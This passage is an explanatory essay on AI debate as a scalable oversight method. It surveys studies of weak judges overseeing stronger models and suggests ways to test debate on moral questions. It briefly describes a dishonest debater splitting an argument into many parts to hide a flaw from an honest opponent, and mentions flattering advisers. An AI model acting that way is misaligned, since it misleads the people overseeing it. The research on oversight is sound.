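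A debate also ends in a forced choice, but unlike in an arena, each debater has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument. Suppose the question is whether "sold as seen" makes the car advertisement acceptable. One debater says the buyer agrees to take the risk. The other replies that the buyer can't agree to a risk only the seller knows about. In an arena, the second argument would appear only if one of the models happened to include it in its answer.

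Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who checks a single written proof can settle the problems in a class called NP. With ideal debaters, the same judge could settle those in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be far larger. The debaters keep narrowing their dispute, so the judge has to check only the last step of the argument. In a small experiment, a judge program had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when two debaters chose them.

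Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the adviser, argues for one answer and the judge may question it before deciding whether to believe it. This resembles an absolute judgment, since nobody presents the opposing case. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it scores 50%. This is a severe test. If an adviser in ordinary use were honest 90% of the time, the same judge would be right 90% of the time.

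### Results on questions with an answer key

Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues tested debate on reading comprehension in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a story and quote from it, but the judges saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments. AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% with no help, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Judges were also more accurate after a debate than with a single adviser. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than it helped the opponent.

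Zachary Kenton and colleagues found narrower benefits in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), which used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When answers were randomly assigned, debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, on all of the tasks. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but the results were mixed when both had the same information. In another test, the models chose which answer to defend, and judges accepted wrong choices less often in debate than in consultancy.

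Training seems to strengthen debate's advantage. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael (2024) found that AI judges became more accurate as models learned to win debates, but not as models learned to persuade a judge without an opponent. The second set-up resembles ordinary RLHF, in which a model is rewarded for pleasing a rater and no opponent is rewarded for objecting.

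In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims, such as claims about COVID-19. The claims had correct answers, but many people already held strong opinions about them. Judges did about 10% better with two opposing advisers than with one, though people with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics did.

The other result is theoretical. A dishonest debater can split an argument into so many parts that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty part. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the opponent doesn't have to locate the error. They proved that an honest debater can then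 succeed without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one, provided the argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in those probabilities. Many moral arguments might not meet that condition, especially those whose conclusion depends entirely on one doubtful premise.

### Moral questions without an answer key

There is no good test of whether debate leads judges to better moral verdicts. Every accuracy figure above depends on an answer that the experimenters already knew, and they have no such answer for a contested moral question. They can measure which side won and how confident the judge was, but both results could reflect either better judgment or more persuasive rhetoric.

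Debate could still help with parts of a moral question. An opponent has good reason to raise questions of fact, such as whether the seller knew about the brakes, and of consistency, such as whether an argument for hiding the fault would also excuse hiding a gas leak. The flattering replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, and a second debater could speak for that person. But the judge must still weigh what remains, such as how much a small lie matters against a friend's feelings, and two skilled debaters might only help the judge justify an existing view.

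The choice of judge would matter as much as it does in an arena. If the judge is also the person in the conflict, the debater who takes their side starts with an advantage, as the flattering adviser did. A judge with no stake would remove that advantage but might know less about the relationship.

Debate can produce an absolute judgment if the debaters argue over whether a single advertisement is acceptable, because the winning position is then a pass or a fail. If they argue instead over which of two dishonest advertisements is better, the verdict, like any other forced choice, does not establish whether either one is acceptable.

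In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025), Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen had models discuss 1,000 everyday conflicts from the same Reddit forum and try to agree on who was to blame. When the models answered at the same time in each round, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in no more than about 3% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. The discussions had no judge, so they did not test Irving and colleagues' proposal. They do show a difficulty for such a test, since the final verdict may depend on which model is less likely to change its verdict.

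Researchers could partly test debate using moral cases on which nearly everyone agrees after reading the full story. They would give judges only a one-sided summary, then have some hear two debaters who had read everything, some hear one adviser, and some hear nobody. If the judges who heard a debate reached the fully informed readers' verdict more often than the other two groups, that would show that debate can convey morally relevant facts. To find out whether debate also improves how judges weigh values, researchers could give every judge the full story and swap which debater defends which side. A judge whose verdict follows the more eloquent debater from one side to the other is responding to the debater rather than to which answer is right.
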